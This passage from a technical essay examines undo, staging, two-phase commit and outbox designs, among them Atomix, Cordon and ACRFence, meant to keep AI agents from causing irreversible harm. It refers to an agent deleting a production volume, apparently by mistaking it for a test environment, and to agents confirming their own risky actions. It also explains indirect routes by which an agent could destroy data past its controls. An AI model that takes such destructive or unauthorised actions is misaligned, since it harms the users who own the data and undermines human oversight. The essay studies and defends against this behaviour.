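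In the rental case, the company could rewind to 13:59, remove the agent's command and replay the clerk's request. The request would now fail because Ortiz has car 31. But the clerk has already told Lam that the car is hers. Brown and Patterson were mainly concerned with this kind of conflict between the repaired state and what people outside the system had seen.

The software treats most differences as harmless or even welcome, since a repair is supposed to change things. Only differences in something a user has already seen need attention. To find them, the software stores a short fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the result during replay. If a message that a user has read is now missing or altered, the software puts an explanation and apology in the mailbox. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the replay changed its contents, the software typically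 cancels the deletion and asks the user to decide again.

Email that the server wrongly rejected was harder to handle. Once the sender has received a final failure notice, they may have phoned the recipient or sent the message elsewhere, so delivering it later could cause confusion. Brown and Patterson's software therefore does not deliver a message after that notice has gone out. To make such cases rarer, it immediately sends a notice that delivery has failed but will be retried, and holds the final one, typically for four hours. If an administrator fixes the fault within that time, the message can still be delivered. Brown and Patterson did not try to unsend mail that had left the server.

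The overhead was modest for 2003. Recording added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to a typical user session, and a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of requests from 10,000 users. For that many users, replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic at peak load. The tests did not measure whether administrators recovered better with the tool. The method also needs a narrow interface through which every request passes. Email has one, and so does a server that an agent can reach only through typed tools. A shell is less suitable, because a recorded command may run a script that has changed before the replay.

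### What undo needs before it protects against an agent

Engineers designed these methods mainly for crashes and honest mistakes, but an agent with broad credentials may damage the copy as well as the original. Undo makes a loss recoverable only under three conditions.

The agent must not be able to delete or overwrite the backup copy through any sequence of calls, including calls that use credentials it might find. Storing the copy with another provider helps only if the agent cannot get the password for that account. A backup program can use an append-only credential, which lets it add new copies but not alter old ones.

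The agent must also be unable to shorten the retention time or purge the copy early. Developers can easily overlook this because retention is often an ordinary setting, separate from anything called "delete". Only an account that the agent never uses should be able to change it. Ending a subscription or closing the account that holds the data may have the same effect as a purge, so those operations need the same protection.

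Finally, someone has to notice the loss before the copy expires. If the delay before noticing follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, meaning that the chance of noticing in the next hour is always the same, then a retention window of length *w* misses this share of losses:

P(missed) = e^(−*w*/*m*)

The delays in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration, since none of the incident reports gives a distribution.

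| Assumed delay before someone notices | Missed with 48 hours | Missed with 7 days | Missed with 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 hours | 1.8% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| Mean of 24 hours | 13.5% | 0.09% | Under 0.001% |
| Mean of 12 hours for 90% of losses, 10 days for the rest | 9.8% | 5.0% | 0.5% |

Halving the mean delay from 24 to 12 hours cuts the missed share by a factor of more than seven, so an alert about every large deletion may help as much as a longer window. The last row is probably more realistic, because people notice a missing live database within minutes, but nobody may open a damaged archive for weeks. Most of the losses missed after 48 hours there come from the tenth that people are slow to notice, and only a much longer window catches them.

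The chance that someone notices a mistake also isn't constant, because it falls on weekends. If an agent deletes a little-used volume at 17:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour recovery window closes on Sunday afternoon, before anybody returns to work. Slow corruption is worse, because backups of the damaged data gradually replace the good ones. In one of Yan's cases, the damaged version of a file had reached the backups before the user saw the problem.

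### Undo systems built for agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to build undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. They argued that people can judge an action's outcome more easily than the code that produces it, so an agent could act first and let the user check afterwards. This is reasonable only if the user can reverse a bad outcome or limit the damage. For actions that cannot be undone, GoEX restricts which services the agent has credentials for.

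GoEX offers two kinds of undo. With the first, a language model writes a reversing command for each action. For databases and files, the system tries the action and its reversal in an isolated environment. Copying a whole database there would be impractical, so the model writes a small imitation of it. The user sees the result of the test before deciding whether to go ahead. A reversal that passes the test may still fail on the real database if the imitation lacks a relevant feature, such as a rule that deletes related records automatically.

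For calls to outside services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reversals and records whether each reversal worked. Patil and colleagues concede that this gives no guarantee, but write that "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". That may be acceptable for a chat message, but not for a production database, where one failed reversal could do lasting damage. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the listed functions, in effect creating a typed interface with a tested inverse for every operation.

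The second kind of undo does not depend on the model. GoEX stores files in Git, or keeps a database transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees that the user can undo a change, within limits. Git tracks only the folder where it was set up, and an open transaction can make other users wait. Patil and colleagues describe a design but report no success rates, so their paper doesn't show how often model-written reversals work.

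Later systems save the agent's environment automatically. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with two existing approaches and proposes a compromise between them. Some frameworks restore only the conversation and miss the changes the agent made to files and running programs. Others save the entire machine at every turn, which is correct but uses too many resources when many agents share a server.

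StateFork, from Columbia University's DAPLab, lets an agent try several repairs from the same saved state, score each result and keep the best one (*StateFork give agents a rewind button*, 2026). DAPLab's Waypoint can supply the saved states. According to DAPLab, Waypoint records changed files as differences from a base version and also saves running processes with their memory, so a restored terminal session continues where it left off.

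A saved state can also include a database. Replit is an online service in which an agent builds and hosts applications. According to its documentation, each checkpoint preserves the database's contents and structure, along with files, settings and the agent's conversation. Restoring the code and database together avoids running old code with a newer database. But if customers are already using the database, going back to a checkpoint would presumably remove whatever they have entered since.

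An agent's database changes are easier to undo if it works on a copy-on-write branch. The developer gives the agent credentials for the branch and keeps the live database's credentials out of its reach. If the agent drops every table, the developer can delete the branch without affecting customers. The live database will have changed in the meantime, so to keep good changes, the developer would usually review the agent's commands and run them on the live database instead of replacing it with the branch. The branch also contains real customer data, and code running on it can still send real emails.

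Undo is uncommon in research on AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only correct a stored fact or reverse part of a workflow, so even fewer can undo an outside effect such as a payment. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because many of the works are about memory and had no particular reason to include undo. Ding and colleagues also call their collection a map of the field, not a full census, so the figure is weak evidence of how many commercial products have an undo button.

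### Agents that repeat an action after a restore

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can cause new damage, because the agent loses its record of what it has done since that point, but the effects of those actions remain. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send 500 dollars by bank transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the agent then crashes, and the framework restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent sends the money again, and the recipient gets 1,000 dollars.

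Banks and other services have a standard protection against repeated requests. Each request includes a unique reference, and the service ignores any request whose reference it has already received. An ordinary program that saves its reference will send the same one when it retries, but a language model writes the request again and may produce a new reference. The bank then processes the retry as a second transfer. Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output.

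Zheng and colleagues tested this with the Claude Code harness, the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Ten runs per condition with one model on one task cannot show how often this happens in general, but the difference leaves little doubt that the restore caused the duplicates.

Users have reported related faults in real software, including emails sent twice, customers charged repeatedly, and an undo in Cursor that also reversed the work of unrelated agents. Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured each tool call takes effect exactly once. Google warns in its framework's documentation that rewinding a session doesn't reverse effects elsewhere. A restore can also give an agent back a single-use approval that it has already used. In the tests, a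 service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected the reused approval, while one that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it.

ACRFence is a proposed adapter between the agent and its tools that would keep a record of irreversible calls outside the restored state. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the record. If the call had the same purpose and differed only in details such as the reference or the time, the adapter would return the earlier result instead of running the call again. If the recipient or another important detail had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built it, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes. A simpler way for a harness to avoid part of the problem could be to create the reference itself and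 store it outside the checkpoint, so that the model can't change it.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out, in a form that a computer can check, what a framework must guarantee when it resumes an agent. It measures five frameworks with three storage systems against those rules, and supplies a repair for the part of the framework that saves and loads checkpoints. Following such rules only prevents a second transfer; getting the first one back still requires a compensating action and the recipient's cooperation.

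### A faster undo for PocketOS

PocketOS's backups did not meet the condition about reach, because the deletion removed them too. A log of database changes, stored elsewhere under credentials the agent could not find, would have let Crane restore his three-month-old copy and replay the changes up to the minute before the deletion. Instead, he reconstructed the bookings by hand with his customers.

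Railway's recovery shows that an action can be undone even when the interface offers no protection, provided that someone else holds the data. But the recovery took until 27 April, and PocketOS had meanwhile resumed work from the old copy. The recovered data would have lacked anything customers entered over that weekend, so somebody presumably had to merge the two copies.

The 48-hour delay that Railway has since added to API deletions removes most of that trouble. Crane learned of the deletion well within 48 hours, so with the delay in place he could have restored the volume himself before anyone began working from another copy. Railway sends the restore link by email, so an agent that holds only an API token cannot decide whether to restore the volume. An agent with access to the same mailbox could also use the link, but doing so would repair the damage.

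## What does holding actions until a commit add?

Railway's 48-hour delay makes a deletion recoverable by postponing the part that destroys data. A delay also works for actions that cannot be reversed once taken, such as sending an email, because a program can discard a message it has not yet sent. Systems built on this idea record and hold an agent's effects, then release or discard them. The commit is the step that makes held effects permanent or visible to others.

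Gray sorted the actions inside a database transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing a temporary file, need no undo. The system must be able to undo protected actions, such as changing a record, if the transaction aborts. Real actions, such as dispensing cash, cannot be undone. Gray required that the real actions of an aborted transaction never become visible to other transactions, which in practice means delaying them until the transaction can no longer abort. He counted the commit as a real action, so whoever controls the commit controls an irreversible action, even if every earlier step was harmless.

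### Two-phase commit

A single database can commit by writing one entry to its log. Committing is harder when a change involves several systems. Suppose the car rental company keeps separate databases for its city and airport branches, and a clerk moves booking 5512 from the city database to the airport one. If only the deletion takes effect, the booking disappears. If only the addition takes effect, both branches reserve a car for the same customer.

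Two-phase commit, a protocol from the 1970s, prevents both outcomes. A program called the coordinator exchanges messages with the two databases, which are the participants:

1. **Prepare.** The coordinator sends each database a request to get ready.
2. **Vote.** Each database checks that it can make its change, saves what it needs to disk and votes yes. If it cannot make the change, it votes no.
3. **Decide.** If every vote is yes, the coordinator records "commit" on its own disk. If a vote is no, or doesn't arrive in time, the coordinator aborts.
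4. **Complete.** The coordinator sends its decision to both databases, and they carry it out.

*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) shows that a successful commit takes 3*N* − 1 messages for *N* participants. In this version, one participant starts by voting yes unprompted. The coordinator then sends *N* − 1 requests, receives *N* − 1 votes and sends *N* commit messages. Moving the booking, with two participants, would take five messages.

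A database can abandon the change for any reason until it votes yes. After that, it must be able to complete the change or drop it, whichever the coordinator decides, even if it crashes and restarts in between. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, it must therefore keep a lasting record of its vote and of everything it needs to honour that vote. Databases usually also lock the affected data, so nobody can change booking 5512 in the meantime.

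This promise can leave the participants stuck. Suppose the coordinator crashes after both databases have voted yes. The airport database cannot safely abandon the change, because the coordinator may have decided to commit and the city database may have deleted its copy of the booking. It cannot safely go ahead either, because the coordinator may have aborted. It has to keep the booking locked until the coordinator recovers. Gray and Lamport propose using 2*F* + 1 coordinators, which can reach a decision as long as *F* + 1 of them work, so three coordinators can survive the loss of one.

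The protocol checks only whether each database can make a change, not whether the change should be made. If an agent wrongly ordered the deletion of every booking at both branches, both databases would vote yes, and the protocol would make sure that neither deletion failed halfway.

### Holding an effect in one place

Staging requires much less cooperation, because only one program has to hold back the effect. When an agent calls `send_email`, an adapter between the agent and the mail server can write the message to a store called an outbox and reply that it has queued the message. A separate program sends the message once it is released. The mail server needs no special features, since it receives nothing until then. But it also hasn't accepted the message in advance, so it may still reject it.

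Many agent products use a simpler arrangement, in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves it before anything runs.

| Method | What exists before the decision | What the decision depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | A promise from every participant to complete its part | Whether all participants voted yes | The change may be a mistake |
| Staging | A record of the exact effect, in one program's store | The rule or person that controls release | The outside service may refuse the effect |
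| Propose and approve | A description of the action | Whether a person accepts the description | The action may do more than the description suggests |

Developers can combine these methods, for example by asking a person to review staged effects. The reviewer needs a list of the 14 branches that would be deleted, because a description like "clean up old branches" doesn't identify them. The system has to store that list, not the rule that produced it, because a rule such as "delete every branch unused for 30 days" may match different branches by the time someone releases the staged deletion.

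The reply to a held call also has to make clear that the action is pending. A Railway customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions had no effect and the volumes still appeared in the list. The customer had been repeating the commands, but Railway had queued the volumes for permanent removal after 48 hours. An agent could easily make the same mistake, and if it were sending emails or payments, each repeated call might queue another one.

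### Who may issue the commit?

Holding an effect protects data only if the agent cannot release it. The pseudocode below separates the two steps of a deletion.

```
function delete_volume(id):   add id to held
                              return "queued, not yet deleted"
function cancel(id):          remove id from held
function release(id):         if id is in held, erase the volume
```

Under this protocol, an agent that has all three functions can still erase any volume. It only has to call `delete_volume` and then `release`, instead of making a single call.

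The extra call might give a model a chance to reconsider, but an agent acting on a false belief will usually still hold it a moment later. The PocketOS agent had apparently guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, so it would probably have confirmed the deletion. In the note-keeping test described earlier, the models that set a `confirm` argument themselves did much the same thing.

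An agent without `release` cannot erase a volume directly. It may still be able to get the person or program that has `release` to erase it, so the protection depends on how that person or program decides when to use `release`.

A person can catch mistakes that no rule covers, but only by reading each request carefully, which people do less well as requests multiply. A fixed check is a program that releases an effect only under stated conditions. It might, for example, release the deletion of a volume only if the hosting company's records show that no production service uses it. The check must rely on records that the agent cannot change, or the agent could make a production volume look like a test volume. If no combination of effects that passes the check can cause an unrecoverable loss, that loss is structurally unavailable to the agent.

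A timer can also release held actions. Abdelwahab has published a simplified version of the program behind Railway's delay. By default, it schedules a deletion for a later time and carries it out unless someone intervenes. This suits losses that people notice quickly, such as a missing live database, but not emails, because a wrong email waiting in the outbox causes no loss that anyone would notice. The safer default for emails is to discard them unless someone releases them, although a forgotten email then never goes out.

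Whichever of these controls the release, the agent must not be able to find the release credentials or edit a held action after review.

### Atomix holds the email but not the bookings

Holding every effect would often make a task impossible. An agent planning a trip needs the airline's reply before it can choose a hotel, but the airline can't reply to a request that is still in a queue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds only some effects. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and then emails a confirmation. The bookings run immediately because the agent can cancel them later, though the hotel charges a fee for this. Atomix holds the email in the adapter. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email.

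Each tool's adapter assigns its effects to one of three main classes:

| Class | Examples | During the task | At commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, possibly at a cost | Database changes, refundable bookings | Atomix runs the call | The effect becomes final | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Bufferable | Writes to local files or memory | Atomix holds the call | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
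| Irreversible | Emails, transfers, physical actions | Atomix holds the call | Atomix runs it | Atomix discards it |

Atomix groups the effects that belong together into a transaction. The orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents, seals the transaction once all its calls have returned. Nothing can join it after that. Atomix also numbers events in order and keeps a number for each resource, called its frontier. The orchestrator may raise a resource's frontier to *e* only when every transaction that uses the resource and has a number below *e* has finished. The commit rule is:

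*T* may commit only if frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

Here *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that transaction *T* has read or may change, and *e*(*T*) is the highest number among its reads and effects. In words, *T* must wait until all earlier work on those resources is finished.

Suppose one agent is changing the dates of a hotel booking in transaction 4. Another agent has read the old dates and queued an email about them in transaction 7. Atomix holds the email until the booking's frontier reaches 7, which requires transaction 4 to finish. When transaction 4 commits, Atomix detects that the booking has changed since the second agent read it. It aborts transaction 7, discards the email and schedules a retry, which will use the new dates.

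The rule concerns only the order of events, so it doesn't catch an action that is itself wrong. If an agent books a hotel in the wrong city, the frontiers advance as usual and the confirmation goes out. Mohammadi and colleagues demonstrate this with 22 invalid changes. Atomix by itself committed all 22, and it committed none after they added a check of the transaction's contents. Developers have to write such a check themselves, but Atomix gives them a good place to run it, just before the commit.

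The rule also depends on the orchestrator raising the frontiers at the right time. When the team made the orchestrator raise them too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order, and when it never raised them, all 200 waited indefinitely.

### Five hundred emails that should not go out

To test the gate on irreversible effects, Mohammadi and colleagues built a workflow that mixed reversible steps with a real outgoing message. They made the workflow abort 100 times for each of five reasons: a failed tool, a timeout, outdated information, a veto by the final check, and the choice of a different plan when an agent had tried several in parallel. They then counted the messages that were still sent.

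| Method | Messages leaked, of 500 | Causes of abort that led to leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 500 | All five |
| Compensation | 400 | All except the veto |
| Atomix with the message wrongly labelled | 300 | Timeout, outdated information, rejected plan |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Failed tool, timeout |
| Atomix | 0 | None |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | None |
| Locks with a log and an explicit gate | 0 | None |

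Compensation, the method behind sagas, leaked most of the messages because it acts only after a message is sent. Checkpoint replay restores an earlier state and repeats the calls, which sends the message again. The three methods with no leaks all held the message back. One of them, try-confirm-cancel, gives each tool separate functions to reserve, confirm and cancel an action. Every method delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of valid workflows, so those three did not avoid leaks by blocking everything.

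The 500 trials are effectively five scenarios repeated 100 times each, because with every method, for each cause of abort, either all messages leaked or none did. The test shows that the program works as designed in those scenarios, but not how often real agents would leak messages, since other causes of failure may exist.

Atomix's advantage over the other two gated methods is that adding tools takes less work. Mohammadi and colleagues put this at about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 for the locking method and 50 for try-confirm-cancel. The difference matters for a company with hundreds of tools, but a company with one dangerous tool could use any of the three.

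The 300 leaks under a wrong label are the most important result for anyone using such a system. The gate worked, but because of the wrong label it was never applied to the message. In a separate test of mistakes in adapters, a wrong effect class leaked 17 irreversible effects in 200 trials, and a missing compensating action leaked 35. Listing too few resources for a tool led to 66 violations of the workflow's rules, while listing too many led to none but makes unrelated work wait. The safe default for an unfamiliar tool is therefore to treat its effects as irreversible and assume it uses a wide range of resources.

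Wrong labels are probably common. Sufi agreed with only about half of the registry labels he reviewed, and no fixed label for file deletion fits both versioned and unversioned folders.

### When the tools themselves fail

Mohammadi and colleagues also ran agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench customer-service tests, and made tool calls fail at random. They counted a task as a clean success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicate or half-finished changes.

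| Method | No added faults (10 tasks) | 10% of calls fail (30 tasks) | 30% of calls fail (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| Compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

At the highest fault rate, Atomix completed 17 tasks and checkpoint replay completed 16. In a larger comparison of 114 runs per method, with 10% of calls failing, Atomix scored 58.8% and checkpoint replay scored 53.5%. Chance could explain both gaps. Both methods did much better than the others, but the size of this lead depends on how the faults occur. When faults came in bursts, Atomix scored 67% and the agent without protection scored 60%. The team compared Atomix with its own versions of the competing methods, not with finished products.

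Checkpoint replay does worse than Atomix when a task includes an irreversible action. In a test with four simulated agents, two contested orders and a final confirmation message, Atomix finished 65% of runs cleanly at the highest fault rate, while checkpoint replay finished 25%. But try-confirm-cancel reached 63%, and two methods of preventing conflicting changes reached 62%. The main protection against unwanted irreversible effects comes from holding them until a commit, which simpler systems can also do. Atomix's frontiers are more useful when several agents work on the same data.

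### Cordon checks the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks the contents of an agent's actions, which Atomix leaves to developers. It holds nearly everything the agent does until the task is ready to commit. Changes to local files go into a "shadow state", a separate version that the agent can read and edit without changing the real files. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. A validator then examines the whole task and either releases all the held changes and actions or discards them all.

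The condition for a commit, slightly simplified, is:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

A task can commit only if it is consistent with what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do and what the system's policy allows. Its outside effects must also still be in the outbox, and its file writes and deletions must still be recoverable.

Checking a task as a whole can catch a leak that checking each step would miss. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a message to coworkers. Each step looks reasonable by itself, and a filter that looks for keys could miss this one because the summary may have changed its form. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the log, so the validator can block the message because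 of where its contents came from.

The shadow state also shows what a command does, regardless of how it is written. In one test, an agent ran a clean-up command inside a folder where it was allowed to work. The command deleted files only in the shadow state, and Cordon discarded the deletions because their number exceeded a limit in its policy. The real files were unaffected. In September's Windows case, a list of 48,218 held deletions would have been hard to miss if the shadow copy had included the folders behind the junctions.

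Discarding held changes also leaves less behind than repairing real files. Chen and colleagues made an agent's step go wrong in five prepared ways, three times each. After Cordon discarded the changes, work could continue in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and work could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15.

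An outbox is hardest to manage when the program crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did. If the program resends the message after restarting, the recipient may get it twice, but if it doesn't, the recipient may never get it. Cordon resends only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves a record for someone to follow up.

### What Cordon's 45 out of 45 means

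The main test contained 45 workflows that each led an agent towards a harmful effect. An agent with no protection committed the effect in all 45. Simple versions of existing defences, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26, and detected five only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

This result is much less decisive than it looks. Chen and colleagues built the workflows by pairing each of nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, so each defence faced only five cases, and the score of 14 is a total across all nine. A company that combined several defences might have stopped more. The team also built the simple versions of those defences themselves and chose risks that involve several steps, which Cordon was designed to catch.

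Every workflow in the set was harmful, so a system that refused every commit would also have scored 45 out of 45. Results on ordinary tasks partly address this concern. The agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it on a subset of τ-bench, and 100% both ways on a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. But those tasks probably included few cases where the user wanted a large deletion or a message based on private files. A fairer test would pair each harmful workflow with a similar-looking legitimate one.

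Cordon's guarantees also cover only what it can observe. A plugin that changes data through its own connection bypasses both the shadow state and the outbox. Cordon either refuses such tools or records that they have crossed the boundary, but recording this does not undo the change.

### Can agents have the guarantees of a database?

Databases guarantee four properties for transactions, known as ACID. Atomicity means that a transaction either happens completely or not at all. Consistency means that the result obeys the database's rules. Isolation means that simultaneous transactions don't interfere with each other, and durability means that committed changes survive failures. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes versions of all four for agents in general.

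Their definition of atomicity is weaker than a database's. An agent's effects should become visible only after the required steps and checks succeed. If any of them fails, the system rolls back or compensates for "recoverable effects". The definition includes no remedy for an irreversible effect that has already happened, so the system also needs something like an outbox to keep such effects from happening early.

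Sun and colleagues built a data-analysis agent that works in short cycles of exploring data, running code and validating the result. Only validated results enter its memory and workspace. Validation includes a check for execution errors and a review by a language model. A small second model also measures how much the evidence from the data raises the probability it assigns to the code. If the increase is small, the agent tries again, because the code may not be based on the data.

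On 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model, Qwen3.5. With GLM-5.2 the lead was smaller, at 77.4% to 74.2%. On one group of tasks, letting failed steps affect later ones cut the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. These results are good evidence that discarding failed work helps an agent reason, but they provide little evidence about irreversible actions, because the benchmark scores answers to questions about data files. A validator based on a model's confidence may be good enough there, since a wrong commit only leads to a wrong answer, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to release a deletion.

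The database properties would not make that decision safe either. A transaction that deletes every booking can be atomic, isolated and durable, and it is consistent unless some rule forbids an empty table. Durability means the deletion would persist after a crash. Sun and colleagues list machine-checkable contracts and typed tool interfaces among the open problems, and these come closer to preventing a harmful commit.

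### Two irreversible effects at different services

Some combinations of effects cannot be made atomic. Suppose the travel agent has to send both a non-refundable deposit by bank transfer and the confirmation email. Atomix can hold both until the commit, but then it has to release them one at a time. If the transfer goes first and the mail server rejects the email, the customer has paid but has no confirmation. If the email goes first, the customer might receive a confirmation for a deposit that never arrived. Retrying helps only with temporary failures. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects occurred.

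The program would need a guarantee that the second effect will succeed before it releases the first, and only the second service can provide one. In two-phase commit, a service gives this guarantee by voting yes. Card payments often have a similar step, in which a shop reserves money on a customer's card and collects it later. Ordinary email servers and most web services have no such step, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a program between an agent and its tools cannot add one.

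A program can usually handle one service that lacks a prepare step. It waits for all the other services to confirm that they can complete their actions, performs the unprepared action, and then completes or cancels the rest depending on the result. If the reply gets lost, it may still be unclear whether the unprepared action happened. With two such services, one action takes effect before it is clear whether the other will succeed. Developers can avoid much of this problem by allowing only one irreversible action per transaction and choosing services with a reserve or authorise step where they exist.

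### The PocketOS deletion under each arrangement

The table applies these methods to the PocketOS agent's request to delete the production volume. The outcomes are inferences from how each method works.

| Arrangement | Probable outcome |
|---|---|
| Two-phase commit between Railway's storage systems | Every system votes yes, and the deletion completes |
| Staging, with the agent able to release | The agent deletes the volume with two calls |
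| Staging, with release after 48 hours | Crane cancels the deletion |
| Staging, with release by Crane | The deletion waits, and Crane can reject it |
| Staging, with a fixed check that refuses production volumes | The deletion never happens |
| Atomix without an added check | The deletion waits for earlier work on the volume, then goes ahead |
| Cordon | The validator blocks the deletion if its policy covers production volumes |

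The outcomes for Atomix and Cordon assume that the request passed through an adapter that recognised it as a deletion. Atomix covers only calls that go through its adapters, and the real agent sent its request directly to Railway. Cordon's sandbox blocks network access for commands by default, so it would probably have stopped the request before the commit stage. But if the user had allowed connections to Railway, the deletion could have run without being held for a commit.

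A hold on deletions at Railway would have applied to every request, including one made with a found token. Another customer had already discovered that the API lacked such a hold. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asked to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

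The hold that Railway has since added to the API would have saved the volume and the backups inside it, but PocketOS would probably still have gone offline. Railway's automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* describes a volume in the 48-hour window as "effectively frozen", so Railway delays the erasure but not the loss of access. If Railway had instead kept the volume running until someone approved the deletion, Crane could have rejected the request without his customers noticing.

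## How can one tell whether an operation is really out of reach?

Railway's hold covers requests to delete a volume, but the safety of the data in it also depends on what else the agent can do to that data. Every technique described so far may likewise block only some of the ways an agent can cause a loss.

### Many ways to lose a file

Suppose a developer takes `delete_file` out of an agent's interface. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, give a catalogue of 599 results that an agent might bring about, and deleting a file is only one of many that destroy data. Here are some of the others:

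| Operation | What it destroys |
|---|---|
| Copy or move another file over it | The old contents |
| Shorten it | Everything after the cut |
| Write zeros over its bytes | The old contents, although the file keeps its length |
| Synchronise its folder with another | Any file that the other folder lacks |
| Check out a Git branch, discarding local changes | Edits that nobody has committed |
| Restore a database from an old backup | Whatever people have entered since the backup |

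An agent with a shell can do all of these, and so can a script it writes. Some losses also result from two calls that look harmless separately. An agent that can move files and empty a temporary folder can destroy any file it can move.

To tell whether an operation is out of reach, developers have to check every state in Reach(*s*), the set of states that the agent's calls can produce from state *s*. This is harder than reading a list of tools, because one call can change what later calls can do. An agent that reads a file may find a token in it, and an agent that starts a helper may give it rights or receive rights from it. Developers therefore need to know which rights the agent could ever have, as well as those it has now.

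### The safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a program can ever gain a right that it does not yet have. They used the kind of table described earlier, with programs as rows and resources as columns. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, then lets Joe run one and read the other:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
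| Joe | execute | read |

Programs change the table through commands. A command checks that certain rights are present and then makes a fixed series of changes. It can add or remove a right, and create or destroy a program or a resource. Sam's command for sharing a file looks roughly like this:

```
command share_reading(giver, receiver, file)
    if giver has "own" for file
    then add "read" to receiver's cell for file
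```

A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that lacked it. The table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak. An owner can always give rights away, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted programs from the table before checking whether a right can leak. A developer checking an agent's rights might remove the administrator, who could grant the agent the right to delete but won't.

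No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. A Turing machine is a simplified computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and rules for what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

Harrison and colleagues showed that a table of rights can imitate any of these machines. Each cell of the tape becomes a program that owns the next one. Its rights to itself record the symbol in the cell and, where the head is, the machine's state. This table shows a tape that reads W, X, Y, with the head on the second cell and the machine in state *q*:

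| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | W | own | |
| Cell 2 | | X, *q* | own |
| Cell 3 | | | Y, end |

Suppose the machine is in state *q* and a rule makes it replace X with Z, move left and enter state *p*. The matching command removes X and *q* from the middle cell, adds Z there, and adds *p* to the cell containing W. If the head moves past the end of the tape, a command creates another program. The right named after the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A general test for leaks would therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, and no general test can do that.

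This means that developers have to work with restricted systems or individual cases, but they can still prove that a particular system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues stress. The table below combines Harrison and colleagues' results with later ones that Bishop summarises in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
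|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes |
| No command creates programs or resources | Yes, but it may take far too long |
| Nothing is ever removed, and each command checks at most two rights | No |
| Nothing is ever removed, and each command checks one right | Yes |
| Three fixed operations, no child with more rights than its parent, and no two types of program that can each lead to the creation of the other | Yes |
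| The four take-grant rules, explained below | Yes, quickly |

If each command can make only one change, no command can both create a program and give it rights, which imitating a Turing machine requires. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the original argument about how hard this case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The restriction is too severe for real systems. Even Sam's command for creating a file makes two changes, because it creates the file and records Sam as its owner.

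Forbidding the creation of new programs and resources makes the number of possible tables of rights finite, but that number can still be enormous. Five programs, ten resources and four kinds of right give 5 × 10 × 4 = 200 entries. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible tables. If programs cannot pass on or acquire rights, only the starting table matters, and a person can read it.

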